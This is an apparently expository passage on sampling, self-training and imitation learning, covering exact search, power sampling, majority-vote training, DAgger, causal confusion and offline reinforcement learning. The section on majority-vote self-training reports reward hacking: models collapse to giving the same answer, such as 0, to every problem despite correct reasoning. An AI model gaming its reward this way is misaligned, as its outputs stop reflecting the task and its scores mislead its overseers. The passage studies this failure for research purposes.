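A low temperature favours the most probable action at each step. A more ambitious method would search for the most probable whole trajectory. Although the most probable single action is usually something that demonstrators do often, the most probable long sequence of actions can be something that they almost never do.

If a coin lands heads 60% of the time, the most probable sequence of 100 tosses is all heads, with probability 0.6¹⁰⁰, or about 6.5 × 10⁻²³. Any particular sequence with 60 heads and 40 tails has probability 0.6⁶⁰ × 0.4⁴⁰, which is about 11 million times smaller. But there are about 1.4 × 10²⁸ sequences with exactly 60 heads and only one with 100. As a result, about 97% of all sets of 100 tosses contain between 50 and 70 heads, and a set with 100 heads will almost certainly never occur in practice.

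Suppose drivers check a mirror in 40% of ten-second intervals, independently of what they did before. Not checking is the most probable action in every interval, so the most probable drive contains no checks at all. Almost no driver would go a hundred intervals without checking, but a model at temperature zero always would, even if it had learned the drivers' habits perfectly. Low temperature removes the less common choice in a situation, whether that choice is a blunder or a useful precaution.

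*On NMT Search Errors and Model Errors* (Stahlberg and Byrne, 2019) describes a way to find the translation to which a machine translation model assigns the highest probability. Each additional word lowers a translation's probability, so the search can abandon any partial translation that is already less probable than the most probable complete one found so far. In a test on 2,169 sentences, the most probable translation was empty for 51.8% of them.

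For example, suppose a good translation has 20 words, and the model gives each a probability of 0.7 because many other wordings are also reasonable. The whole translation then has a probability of about 0.0008. If the model gives an immediate end-of-sentence marker a probability of 0.001, the empty translation is more probable than the good one. Sampling from the model would almost never produce the empty translation, but a search for the most probable output would find it.

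The standard method at the time, beam search, kept only a few partial translations at each step. When it kept ten, it missed the most probable translation for 57.7% of sentences, which improved its results. It scored 30.3 on BLEU, a measure of overlap with a human translation out of 100, while exact search scored 2.1. Stahlberg and Byrne also tried forbidding very short outputs, but exact search then tended to return translations only slightly longer than the new minimum. A larger model returned empty translations for 25.8% of sentences. These results are for translation systems from 2019, and the rate for a current language model could be very different. But the arithmetic behind them applies to any model of long sequences.

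### Favouring probable answers without taking the most probable one

There is a range of compromises between ordinary sampling and an exact search. *Reasoning with Sampling* (Karan and Du, 2025) applies one to base language models, which have learned to predict text but have not been trained further with rewards. The method samples a whole answer x with probability proportional to p(x)^α, where p is the base model's distribution. At α = 1 this is ordinary sampling. Larger values favour probable answers more strongly, and as α grows without limit, only the most probable answer remains.

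This differs from lowering the temperature to 1/α, which acts on one step at a time. In an example adapted from Karan and Du, a model has three possible solutions to a problem. One begins with "factorise" and has probability 0.44. The other two begin with "expand" and have probability 0.28 each. A temperature of 0.5 squares the probabilities of the first words, 0.44 and 0.56, so the model begins with "expand" 62% of the time. With α = 2, the method squares the probabilities of the complete solutions instead, so the model begins with "factorise" 55% of the time. The method favours a first step that leads to one likely solution over a first step that leads to several less likely ones.

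Nobody can compute p(x)^α for every possible answer, so Karan and Du approximate the distribution by repeated rewriting:

1. The base model writes a block of 192 tokens (words or fragments of words) at a low temperature.
2. A program picks a random position in the text so far, and the model rewrites everything from there to the end of the block.
3. The program replaces the old version with the new one with probability

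   A = min{1, [p(new) / p(old)]^α × q(old | new) / q(new | old)}

   where q(new | old) is the probability of proposing the new version when starting from the old one.
4. After ten attempts at rewriting, the model writes the next block, and the program returns to step 2.

The ratio of q terms corrects for the model proposing some versions more often than others. The procedure can still accept a less probable version, so it samples from a distribution rather than only searching for the most probable version. The program receives no feedback on whether an answer is correct.

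Karan and Du compared this *power sampling* with models that reinforcement learning had trained on mathematics problems with known answers. These are some of the accuracies, in per cent:

| Base model and test | Ordinary sampling | Low temperature | Power sampling | Trained on rewards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, mathematics | 49.6 | 69.0 | 74.8 | 78.5 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, programming | 32.9 | 51.2 | 57.3 | 53.7 |
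| Phi-3.5-mini, mathematics | 40.0 | 47.8 | 50.8 | 40.6 |
| Phi-3.5-mini, programming | 21.3 | 58.5 | 73.2 | 13.4 |

Power sampling raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's mathematics score by 25 percentage points, bringing it close to the reward-trained version. Sampling at a low temperature was enough to gain 19 of those points. Power sampling's large margins over reward training for Phi-3.5-mini are less impressive than they look, because reward training barely improved that model at mathematics and made it worse at programming. Power sampling also generated nearly nine times as many tokens as ordinary sampling.

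Accuracy on the mathematics test was highest at α = 4 and lower at smaller and larger values. More probable answers were more often correct, but only up to a point, as one would expect from the coin example.

*What RL Brings to Reasoning* (Zhang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) independently tested the method on three other base models and found weaker results. On the same mathematics test, the method scored 2.35 to 3.5 percentage points higher than standard sampling and about 8 to 12 points lower than reward-trained models. The gains were smaller than Karan and Du's partly because standard sampling here already used a temperature of 0.6. Karan and Du's gains over low-temperature sampling on this test were between 3 and 8 points.

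On harder problems from the AIME, an American mathematics competition, Zhang, Lu and colleagues found no consistent gain. For the larger of the two models they tested on these problems, power sampling did worse than taking the most probable token at every step. The share of responses without a final answer rose from 12.2% to 22.4%, and the share ending in repetition from 6.7% to 13.1%. Any method that favours probable text risks repetition, because a phrase that has already appeared several times becomes easy to predict. Longer solutions also give the rewriting procedure more text to search, and ten attempts per block may not be enough.

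Power sampling can be made more efficient. Guo, Guo and colleagues (2026) observe in *Sample Where You Struggle* that it differs from ordinary sampling mainly at a few points where the model is uncertain, so rewriting from random positions wastes effort. Their sampler concentrates on those points, much as the gains in chess were concentrated in a few positions. *Power-SMC* (2026) uses a faster procedure that can process many candidates in parallel, and it equals or beats the rewriting procedure in 13 of 16 combinations of model and test. Both methods aim for the same target distribution as the rewriting procedure, so they don't help if the most probable answers are wrong.

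### Training a model on its own answers

Power sampling repeats its extra work for every answer. The alternative is to train the model so that it gives its favoured answers more often under ordinary sampling. *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues, 2025) does this with majority votes. The model writes 32 solutions to each mathematics problem. A program treats the most common final answer as correct and gives a reward of one to every solution that reaches it and zero to the rest. Reinforcement learning then updates the model, and the process repeats with the updated model on the next problems. This is reward-based training, but the reward measures only agreement among the model's own answers.

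The early gains were large. At its best, the model was about twice as accurate as the base model on competition problems outside the training set. With two of the three training sets, it matched a model trained on the true answers. With the third, a harder set of about 17,000 problems, it reached 75% of that model's final performance.

On the harder set, performance peaked after 400 to 600 training steps and then collapsed, just as the reward rose sharply. The model was writing nearly random text followed by the same final answer to almost every problem. Shafayat and colleagues explain that a model that always gives the same answer earns the maximum reward because its answers all match. This is *reward hacking*, scoring highly in a way that the score's designers did not intend.

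*When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) gives two examples of this from a model trained on science questions. Asked how much sucrose to dissolve in water for a solution, the model correctly calculated 68.4 grams but gave 0 as its final answer. On a question about the top speed of a wheel, it derived the right formula and again answered 0. The model could evidently still do the reasoning, but the reward no longer depended on it. Both responses received the full reward because all the other samples also ended in 0.

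The process resembles lowering the temperature a little in every round. He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, give a formula for it. Let p be the probability of the majority answer, and let β be the weight of a penalty on the KL divergence from the current model. If training in one round reached its optimum, the new probability would be

p′ = p e^(1/β) / [p e^(1/β) + 1 − p]

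With β = 1, an answer that starts at 40% rises to 64%, then 83%, then 93%. Real training takes smaller steps in the same direction. The formula doesn't depend on whether the answer is correct, so in the chess example it would settle on the best move if the three players make different mistakes, but on the mistake if they share one.

He, Zuo and colleagues then trained a small model on 25 mathematics problems, one at a time, with a reward for confidence in its own text. In 22 cases, training only raised the model's confidence in the answer it already preferred, whether right or wrong. Two answers changed from wrong to right and one from right to wrong.

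They also compared five ways of rewarding a model for its confidence or agreement, and found that the way training failed depended on the formula. Rewarding the probability of the whole text led to very short answers, because every extra word lowers that probability. The same bias produced the empty translations. Averaging confidence over the words removed the advantage of short answers but led to repetition. Training deteriorated most slowly with majority voting and with self-certainty, which rewards next-word distributions that are far from uniform. Even with the most stable settings they found, training collapsed after about 1,000 steps.

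Two other papers examine the cause of the collapse. *When Self-Belief Misleads* (2026) repeated majority-vote training but left out the problems on which the majority was wrong. Training then remained stable, which suggests that wrong majorities drive the collapse. Leaving out these problems is not a practical remedy, because it requires the true answers. *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement* (2026) attributes the collapse more to the number of problems. A habit such as always giving the same number is rewarded on every problem, whereas learning to solve one problem is rewarded only on that one, so with enough problems the model learns the habit instead of the solutions.

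This would explain why training on small sets is safer. When Shafayat and colleagues trained a model on 30 test problems, its answers to each problem soon all matched, the learning signal disappeared, and accuracy stayed high. Small sets can help even when the model starts out wrong. He, Zuo and colleagues trained a model on individual problems for which the rewarded answer was mostly incorrect, and it still learned to solve two other problems.

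It is less clear whether collapse is inevitable on large sets. He, Zuo and colleagues found that nearly all their settings eventually deteriorated, whereas *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement* reports that models that start out confident never collapse, even in much longer training. A confident model could still remain stable while giving wrong answers. *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (2026) says the conditions for success are unsettled. It also notes that some reported gains may occur because the test problems were already in a model's training data, or because even a reward unrelated to correctness can improve some models.

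There are several ways to delay or prevent the collapse. Shafayat and colleagues could stop training near peak accuracy by checking the model on 1% of the problems, for which they had true answers. Training on the easiest third of the problems also delayed the collapse. *Co-rewarding* (2025) also has the model answer a rephrased version of each question, and its voting accuracy stayed stable while that of plain majority voting declined sharply. The simplest remedy was to let the original model vote once on every problem and keep those labels fixed. This performed about as well as continuous voting and was much more stable, because the model could no longer change the labels it was learning from. However, fixed labels preserve every mistake on which the original model's answers agreed.

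## Why do small imitation errors grow when the model acts?

Around 1990, a small neural network called ALVINN (Autonomous Land Vehicle In a Neural Network) could learn to steer a converted Chevrolet van at Carnegie Mellon University along a road from about five minutes of human driving. It turned a coarse camera image into a steering direction. Pomerleau pointed out in *Rapidly Adapting Artificial Neural Networks for Autonomous Navigation* that, because the human driver kept to the middle of the road, the training examples never showed how to get back there. When the network drove by itself, it sometimes drifted towards the edge and had no example of how to correct this.

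Pomerleau generated the missing examples artificially. For each camera image, a program computed 14 more, showing the road as it would look if the van were up to 1.25 metres to one side or pointing up to 6 degrees off course. A simple steering model supplied the correction for each one. With these images in its training set, ALVINN drove at the van's top speed of 20 miles per hour, including on stretches of road where it had not trained. The method depends on using geometry to calculate how the road looks from a different position, and for most tasks nobody can calculate what the world will look like after a mistake.

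### How the cost grows with the length of the task

*Compounding error* is the growth of small imitation errors as each one leads to less familiar situations. In the simplest model of it, the imitator takes a wrong action with probability ε at each step, and after its first mistake it is lost for the rest of the task. A first mistake at step t has probability ε(1 − ε)^(t−1) and costs T − t + 1 steps, where T is the length of the task. Adding up the possibilities gives

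expected lost steps = T − (1 − ε) × [1 − (1 − ε)^T] / ε

If the imitator recovers from each mistake immediately, a mistake costs only one step and the expected total is εT. With ε = 0.001, the two cases compare as follows:

| Length of task | Steps lost without recovery | Steps lost with immediate recovery |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 4.9 | 0.1 |
| 200 | 18.8 | 0.2 |
| 1,000 | 368 | 1 |

Doubling the length from 100 to 200 steps nearly quadruples the loss when the imitator can't recover. A longer task gives the imitator more chances to make its first mistake and more steps to lose afterward. As long as εT is small, the sum is close to εT²/2. At 1,000 steps the growth has begun to level off, because the imitator can't lose more steps than the task has.

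Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010) prove a general bound in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*. If an imitator disagrees with the demonstrator at a rate of ε, and the penalty at each step is at most 1, its total penalty over T steps exceeds the demonstrator's by at most T²ε. For some tasks the excess does grow this fast. The rate ε applies only to situations that the demonstrator visits, so a driving policy can match 99.9% of recorded actions and still be wrong every time it is near the edge of the road, where the demonstrator rarely drove.

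Ross and colleagues observed this in Super Tux Kart, a racing game, on a floating track where a kart can fall off at any point. A simple controller learned to steer from a person's laps. Training it on more laps did not reduce the number of falls, because the laps were nearly all alike and didn't show how to recover. In Super Mario Bros., the demonstrator always jumped well before reaching an obstacle. The imitator sometimes got stuck against one, because the recordings never included that position.

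### DAgger: asking about the imitator's own mistakes

To fill this gap, Ross and colleagues introduced DAgger, short for Dataset Aggregation. In its simplest form it works like this:

1. The demonstrator performs the task, and a program fits a policy to the recordings.
2. The policy performs the task itself, mistakes included.
3. The demonstrator gives the action they would have taken in each situation that the policy reached.
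4. The program adds these answers to all the earlier data and fits a new policy to the whole collection.
5. Steps 2 to 4 repeat, and the program keeps the policy that does best in validation.

The training data then include the situations the imitator's errors produce. On the floating track, the kart almost never fell after five rounds and never fell after 15. Mario learned to get unstuck. The benefit was smaller when a mistake barely changed the next input. DAgger raised accuracy from 83.6% to 85.5% in reading handwritten words letter by letter, where an error changes only the next input's record of the previous letter.

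Ross and colleagues prove that, after enough rounds, some policy in the sequence incurs at most about uTε more total loss over T steps than the demonstrator. Here ε is the lowest average error that any available policy achieves on the collected situations, and u is the most loss that one wrong action can add if the demonstrator takes over immediately afterwards. If a driver can correct a swerve within a few steps, u is small and the extra loss grows in proportion to T. But u can be as large as T if a wrong action sends the car over a cliff, and the extra loss can then grow quadratically again.

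DAgger requires much more work from the demonstrator than recording a demonstration does. According to *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2025), the demonstrator has to judge whether they agree with the imitator's action in each situation it visits and, if not, what it should have done. Twenty rounds of kart racing, at about 1,000 images per lap, came to about 20,000 steering labels. The Mario experiment used 100,000 labels, and its demonstrator was a planning program with access to the game's internal state. The imitator must also act while it is still bad at the task, which is harmless in a game but not in a real van. Some later methods reduce the demonstrator's work by consulting them only when the imitator is uncertain.

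### Situations that no demonstration contains

Rajaraman, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning*, asked whether a cleverer method could avoid the quadratic growth without such help. They consider tasks with |S| possible situations and T steps, each worth between 0 and 1 points. The imitator has n demonstrations, and the demonstrator may follow a different rule at every step. For any learning method, they prove, there is a task on which it falls short of the demonstrator by at least the order of

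min{T, |S|T²/n}

Behaviour cloning matches this bound when the demonstrator is deterministic, meaning they always take the same action in the same situation at the same step. No other method can improve on behaviour cloning by more than a constant factor across all such tasks.

Their worst case resembles a quiz. Each right answer scores a point and brings a new random question, but a wrong answer ends the scoring for good. One question is common, and each of the others has a probability of 1/(n + 1) per draw, where n is the number of demonstrations. At any given step, a particular rare question has about a 37% chance of not appearing in any demonstration. If it comes up at that step when the imitator plays, the imitator has to guess.

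Suppose there are 100 rare questions, two possible answers to each, and 9,999 demonstrations. At each step, the imitator has a 1% chance of facing a rare question and about a 0.37% chance of facing one that no demonstration covers at that step. Half its guesses are wrong, so it has about a 0.18% chance of failing at each step. Over 1,000 steps, it has an 84% chance of failing at least once, even though it copies every demonstrated answer perfectly.

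Asking the demonstrator during play does not improve the bound. After a wrong answer, there are no quiz questions left to ask the demonstrator about, so the imitator learns most by following the demonstrator throughout, which produces another ordinary demonstration. DAgger's advantage in the kart game depended on being able to recover from mistakes, which is impossible in the quiz.

An imitator can do better if it starts with an accurate model of how the world responds to every action. Rajaraman and colleagues give a method for this case whose loss grows at most as T^1.5. It copies the demonstrator wherever the recordings allow, and elsewhere it chooses actions that lead to the same mix of situations as the demonstrator's actions.

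### When the length of the task stops mattering

Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, reached a much more favourable result for behaviour cloning with the log loss. Let Π be the set of policies that training can choose from, |Π| the number of them, and R the highest total reward possible in one trajectory. Then, with probability at least 1 − δ,

demonstrator's reward − imitator's reward ≤ 8R × log(2|Π|/δ) / n

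With a million candidate policies and 14,000 demonstrations, the imitator loses at most about 1% of R, with 95% confidence, regardless of the number of steps, T. If every step can earn a point, R equals T, so the loss grows in proportion to T instead of T².

The result assumes that the demonstrator is deterministic, the demonstrations are independent, and training finds the policy with the lowest log loss. It also assumes *realisability*, which means that the demonstrator's own policy is one of the candidates.

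The proof starts from the fact that the log losses of single steps add up to the log loss of a whole trajectory. Minimising them therefore fits the distribution of whole trajectories. Foster and colleagues measure the fit with the squared Hellinger distance,

D² = sum over trajectories τ of [√p(τ) − √q(τ)]²

where p is the demonstrator's distribution and q the imitator's. The distance is 0 if the two are identical and 2 if they have no trajectory in common. After training it is at most 2 log(|Π|/δ)/n, again with probability at least 1 − δ.

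They then show that the lost reward is at most 4R × D². Imagine the imitator driving while the demonstrator sits beside it and announces what they would do. Now swap their seats. Until they first disagree, the two journeys are the same, so the chance of at least one disagreement doesn't depend on who is driving. Unfamiliar situations arise only after a disagreement, and whatever happens there can cost no more than R. (The same reasoning limits how often the imitator can cause a disaster that the demonstrator never causes.)

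The calculation that gave 368 lost steps kept ε at 0.001 however long the task was, so it doesn't contradict this. A deterministic policy that errs once in 1,000 steps would disagree with the demonstrator at least once in 63% of 1,000-step demonstrations. Ten such demonstrations would reveal an error with a probability above 99.99%. Although a longer task gives an imitator more chances to fail, its demonstrations also provide more evidence against each wrong policy during training.

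The lower bound from Rajaraman and colleagues is consistent with this because its log|Π| term depends on whether the rule can change between steps. In a task with ten situations, two actions and 100 steps, there are 2¹⁰ possible policies if one rule applies at every step, and log|Π| is about 7. If each step can have its own rule, there are 2¹⁰⁰⁰ policies, and log|Π| is about 693. A recording of step 5 then gives no information about what to do at step 6, so the extra factor of T returns and the loss is again quadratic when every step earns a reward. Most imitators use the same network weights at every step, so the single-rule case is closer to practice in this respect.

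Realisability is the more doubtful assumption. Foster and colleagues show that if even the best available policy makes some mistakes, the guarantee for a version of cloning that counts mistakes again includes the best policy's error rate multiplied by RT, and that no better guarantee is possible in general. The kart's controller was a linear function of pixel colours and could hardly have represented how a person drives, which may be why extra laps helped it so little.

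Demonstrators who vary their actions are also harder to imitate. The loss can shrink in proportion to 1/√n instead of 1/n, and in the worst case the imitator needs on the order of T² demonstrations when every step earns a reward. Asking the demonstrator doesn't remove this worst case either, though it can help a great deal on particular tasks, such as when the demonstrator's first move is complicated but any mistake in it is easy to correct.

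In experiments with a simulated walking figure and an Atari game, Foster and colleagues found that the loss did not grow with length when they scaled the total reward to stay constant. The demonstrator was a trained network, and they gave the imitator the same network design, which guaranteed realisability. In a third task, closing nested brackets in the right order, the loss did rise with length. Longer strings needed a more complex policy, and therefore a larger set of candidate policies.

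### Continuous actions

An imitator can steer within a hundredth of a degree of the demonstrator and still disagree at every step, which makes a guarantee based on the chance of any disagreement useless. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) shows that these errors can grow exponentially, much faster than quadratically.

The result holds even for apparently easy tasks, in which the demonstrator is smooth and deterministic and the effect of any disturbance fades exponentially by itself. It covers imitators that are also smooth, react only to the current situation, and are either deterministic or add the same kind of noise everywhere. For the worst such task, the imitator's error when it acts for T steps is at least on the order of 1.05^T times the error achievable in the demonstrator's situations, up to a ceiling. That factor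 is about 130 after 100 steps and 17,000 after 200. The result applies however the learning program uses the demonstrations, even if the program is also given the reward, as long as it can't try actions in the environment.

A simplified example shows how this can happen. Let x be a vehicle's distance from the centre line and u its steering correction:

- In world A, the next distance is 0.5x + u. The demonstrator there uses u = −1.2x, so the next distance is −0.7x.
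- In world B, the next distance is −0.5x + u. The demonstrator there uses u = 1.2x, so the next distance is 0.7x.

Each demonstrator shrinks a deviation by 30% per step. But using A's rule in world B makes the next distance −1.7x, so the deviation grows by 70% per step. If the demonstrators never leave the line, x is always zero and the imitator can't tell from the recordings which world it is in. In this example it could avoid the risk by doing nothing, since deviations halve in both worlds when u = 0. Simchowitz and colleagues construct their tasks so that a smooth policy cannot avoid the risk this way and still match the demonstrated actions.

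More complicated policies can avoid the bound. In a simulation of one such difficult system, a network trained on squared error drifted badly, and a diffusion policy drifted less. The drift shrank further when the diffusion policy carried out four or eight actions at a time without new observations, presumably because the stable system absorbed errors before the policy could react to them. The diffusion policy helped even though the demonstrator had only one valid action in each situation, whereas the usual argument for such policies is that they can represent several. Even so, every learned policy eventually did worse than taking no action.

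Exponential growth is a worst case. The simulated walker in Foster and colleagues' experiments also has continuous actions, but its loss did not grow with length. Simchowitz and colleagues prove that ordinary behaviour cloning avoids exponential growth if the demonstrations are spread widely enough around the usual path, much as ALVINN's shifted images were. If the system is unstable by itself, though, errors grow exponentially in the worst case for any method that only observes demonstrations.

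### Copying a correlate instead of a cause

ALVINN also failed for a reason unrelated to drifting. It had learned to drive along a poorly defined dirt road with a ditch on the right, but it swerved from side to side when it drove the same road in the opposite direction. Pomerleau inspected the network and found that it had learned to steer mainly by the ditch, which was now on the left.

*Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (2019) calls this kind of error *causal misidentification*. The standard example is a car whose camera view includes a brake light on the dashboard. The light comes on when the driver brakes, and braking lasts for several steps, so in the recordings a lit brake light predicts braking very well.

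Suppose 10,000 recorded steps contain 100 episodes of braking, each ten steps long, and the light shows whether the driver braked on the previous step. The rule "brake if the light is on" is wrong on the first step of each episode and on the first step after it ends, so it makes 200 errors and is 98% accurate. But an imitator that follows this rule never brakes, because the light is off when it starts and only braking turns it on.

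The 200 errors distinguish the rule from the driver's rule. If the hazards are visible and the model can represent the driver's rule, it should learn that rule given enough recordings. But if the camera doesn't show what the driver reacted to, the light remains the best predictor of braking however many recordings there are. *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* and *Causal Imitation Learning under Expert-Observable and Expert-Unobservable Confounding* (2025) both describe the hazard as a hidden cause of the braking and the light.

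The survey *Causal Machine Learning* (2022) points out that more information can make an imitator worse. If the model couldn't see the light, it would have to learn to look for pedestrians. DAgger can also help, because the imitator drives towards a pedestrian with the light off and the demonstrator answers "brake". *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* found evidence of the problem in realistic settings but tested its remedy only in simpler, synthetic ones.

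### Treating one's own actions as evidence

An imitator can make a related mistake about its own past. Suppose a road forks and one branch is flooded. The drivers in the recordings know from the radio which branch is flooded, and they take the dry one 95% of the time. The imitator has no radio, so it copies the overall pattern and turns left half the time.

In the recordings, a driver who has turned left is on a dry road 95% of the time. If the model treats its own left turn as though an informed driver had made it, it will drive on at full speed. But the model chose at random, so the chance that the road is dry is still 50%. *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* calls this mistake *causal delusion* and credits the concept to 2021 work by Ortega and colleagues.

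The error lies in which probability the model uses. Let z be the hidden fact (which branch is flooded) and a the turn. For a turn that an informed driver made,

P(z | a) is proportional to P(z) × P(a | z)

If the imitator chose a turn without access to z, the turn itself carries no information about z. The right probability of z given that turn is therefore P(z | do(a)) = P(z), where "do" marks an action imposed from outside. Observations after the turn, such as water on the road, are still evidence about z.

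More recordings of informed drivers would not help, because they would only make the 95% estimate more precise. A language model may make the same mistake if it invents a date and then continues like a writer who had looked it up. The remedy is data in which the imitator chose the action. If the imitator turns at random and a driver with a radio then says what to do next, the branch it took will be flooded in half of these new examples. In those examples, the driver will say to turn back.

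## How does training on demonstrations compare with training on rewards?

Training on rewards requires a score for the agent's behaviour and an environment to practise in, while behaviour cloning requires neither. By practising, the agent experiences the consequences of its own mistakes, so small errors are less likely to grow unchecked. The score lets it learn to prefer actions that no demonstrator took. Both take substantial resources to provide. Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis point out that reinforcement learning often needs thousands or millions of steps of interaction, whereas imitation usually trains faster because the demonstrations supply the right action directly.

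In adversarial imitation, the learner practises without an external score, while in *offline reinforcement learning* it learns from scored recordings without practising. Including these methods in comparisons helps to separate the effect of the score from the effect of practice.

### Behaviour that is easier to judge than to show

People can recognise a good backflip by a robot with one leg and no arms, even though they can't demonstrate one with such a body. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) taught a simulated robot of this kind to do backflips by watching pairs of short video clips and choosing the better clip in each pair. After 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour, the robot could flip, land upright and do it again.

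Three processes ran at the same time:

1. The robot acted, and reinforcement learning changed its policy to increase a predicted reward.
2. A program picked pairs of clips, each one or two seconds long, and a person chose the better one, called them equal or declined to compare them.
3. A network adjusted its reward predictions to fit all the choices so far.

If R_A and R_B are the predicted rewards added up over clips A and B, the network's basic model of the person is

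P(prefers A) = e^(R_A) / [e^(R_A) + e^(R_B)]

If the totals R_A and R_B are 2 and 1, the predicted chance that the person chooses A is 73%. If they choose B, training lowers R_A and raises R_B. The full method also assumes that people answer at random 10% of the time, which lowers the predicted chance to 71%.

The robot's first movements were random, so no part of the backflip came from a demonstration. Christiano and colleagues also tested the method on eight standard tasks with simulated robots, where training on 700 human comparisons gave nearly the same results as training on the true reward. Results on Atari games were mixed. In a driving game, training on human feedback worked better than training on the game's own score, because people rewarded any progress towards overtaking. In Qbert, where short clips are hard to judge, the agent never got past the first level.

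The comparisons had to continue throughout training. When all of them came from the beginning, an agent playing Pong sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to win any, so volleys went on indefinitely. The policy had reached situations that the comparisons didn't cover, and the predicted reward was wrong there. A driving policy trained on demonstrations has much the same problem when it drifts off the road. The remedy is also similar to DAgger, in that people keep giving feedback on the situations that the current policy reaches.

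A reward inferred from demonstrations may not be useful in situations they don't cover. In *BC-IRL*, Szot, Zhang and colleagues (2023) gave a standard inference method four demonstrations of an agent moving to the centre of a plane. The inferred reward was high only near the demonstrated paths, so it gave little guidance to an agent that started elsewhere. Their alternative trains a policy on the current reward, measures how well that policy matches the demonstrated actions, and adjusts the reward to improve the match. Since the policy explores away from the demonstrations, the reward has to be useful there too. In difficult tests with new starting points and goals, this method succeeded more than twice as often as the competing methods.

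### Go with and without human games

The best-known comparison comes from the board game Go. *Mastering the Game of Go with Deep Neural Networks and Tree Search* (Silver, Huang and colleagues, 2016) described AlphaGo, the program that beat the champion Lee Sedol four games to one in March 2016. The researchers first trained a network on about 30 million positions from human games, and it learned to predict the human's move 57% of the time. They then had versions of the network play each other and trained it on wins and losses. The resulting network won more than 80% of its games against the one trained only on human games.

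AlphaGo's search used the network cloned from human games to suggest moves, even though the network trained on rewards was the stronger player. The program played better that way, presumably because humans choose among a variety of promising moves, while reward training concentrates on a single best one. A weaker player can therefore be a better source of candidate moves if something else, such as AlphaGo's search, evaluates them.

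Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, trained AlphaGo Zero without human games, starting from random play with only the rules. After three days it won 100 games to none against the version that had played Lee Sedol. They also trained a network of the same design on human games. That network was better at predicting human moves and played better at first, but the self-taught one became the stronger player within a day.

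However, Go is unusually well suited to training on rewards. A computer can easily play millions of games, the simulation is exact, and every game ends with an undisputed winner.

### The same recordings with and without scores

Rewards can still be useful when the learner cannot practise. *When Should We Prefer Offline Reinforcement Learning Over Behavioral Cloning?* (Kumar, Hong and colleagues, 2022) compares the two approaches on fixed sets of recordings. In what follows, H is the effective length of the task, |S| is the number of situations, N is the number of recorded steps, and rewards are scaled so that no trajectory earns more than 1. C* measures how badly the data match ideal behaviour. It is the largest ratio, over all pairs of situation and action, of the pair's frequency under an optimal policy to its frequency in the data. If the data come from an optimal policy, C* is 1.

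Apart from constants and logarithmic factors, cloning falls short of the optimum by at most

(C* − 1)H/2 + |S|H/N

and a cautious form of offline reinforcement learning by at most

√(C*|S|H/N) + C*|S|H/N

Take 100 situations, an effective length of 100 and a million recorded steps. With perfect demonstrations, the bounds are 0.01 for cloning and 0.11 for offline learning. If C* rises to 1.01, the bound for cloning jumps to 0.51, while the other stays at about 0.11. More data would not help much, because N doesn't appear in the first term for cloning: extra recordings of flawed behaviour only make the copy of the flaws more exact. (These are upper limits, so the actual losses could be smaller.)

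Kumar and colleagues prove that, with perfect demonstrations and no further assumptions about the task, no method can guarantee much less than |S|H/N, which cloning already achieves. The advantage of scores depends on the structure of the task. A robot crossing a wide room can take many paths to a narrow doorway, and its exact action matters only at the doorway. A method trained with scores can learn that most actions in the room are good enough. Cloning has no scores, so it tries to reproduce the demonstrator's precise choices everywhere. The advantage of scores disappears on a path along a cliff edge, where every step matters.

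Their experiments used conservative Q-learning, or CQL, which estimates the future reward of each action and deliberately keeps its estimates low for actions the data don't support. These are the success rates, in per cent, on three simulated tasks for a robot arm:

| Task | Cloning, expert data | CQL, expert data, untuned | CQL, expert data, tuned | CQL, noisy data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open, then grasp | 33.2 | 22.8 | 51.9 | 92.4 |
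| Close, open, then grasp | 17.4 | 20.0 | 49.7 | 90.3 |
| Pick, place, open, then grasp | 14.5 | 12.3 | 23.5 | 85.7 |

The noisy data set was as large as the expert one but contained failed attempts by a less reliable version of the program that had supplied the expert data. CQL learned more from the noisy data than from clean successes, because the noisy data covered many situations away from the ideal path and the scores showed which attempts ended well. An imitator trained to follow every attempt would copy the failures. But the last column differs in both data and method, so the smaller gap between cloning and tuned CQL on expert data is the fairest measure of what scores add. The tuning used no extra practice.

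CQL's advantage over cloning nearly vanished on human demonstrations. On four tasks with a simulated hand, tuned CQL did better at hammering (78.1% against 71.0%), worse at opening a door (79.1% against 86.3%) and about the same at turning a pen. Neither method ever moved an object to a target. Results varied by about five to nine points between runs, so none of these gaps is good evidence that either method is better. In a large maze, cloning reached the goal about 5% of the time and CQL never did.

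### Driving in difficult scenes

Lu, Fu and colleagues (2022), in *Imitation Is Not Enough*, compared imitation and rewards on more than 100,000 miles of driving in San Francisco, cut into ten-second scenes. They used a separate model to predict which scenes would lead to a collision or a near miss, and tested each method on the hardest 1% and on a sample of all scenes. Their own method maximises

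expected total reward + λ × average log π(a | s) over the recorded actions

where λ sets the weight of imitation. In familiar scenes both parts guide the policy, and in unfamiliar ones mostly the reward does. The reward covers only safety. A car loses points when it comes within a metre of another vehicle or of the edge of the road, and more points the closer it gets. Imitation has to supply the rest of good driving.

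The versions below all trained on the hardest 10% of the data. A failure is a scene with at least one collision or departure from the road, and progress is the distance driven divided by the distance the human driver covered.

| Training | Failures, hardest 1% | Failures, all scenes | Progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour cloning | 5.79% | 3.64% | 98% |
| Adversarial imitation | 4.21% | 2.45% | 97% |
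| Rewards alone | 4.33% | 5.60% | 71% |
| Cloning and rewards | 2.59% | 2.81% | 88% |

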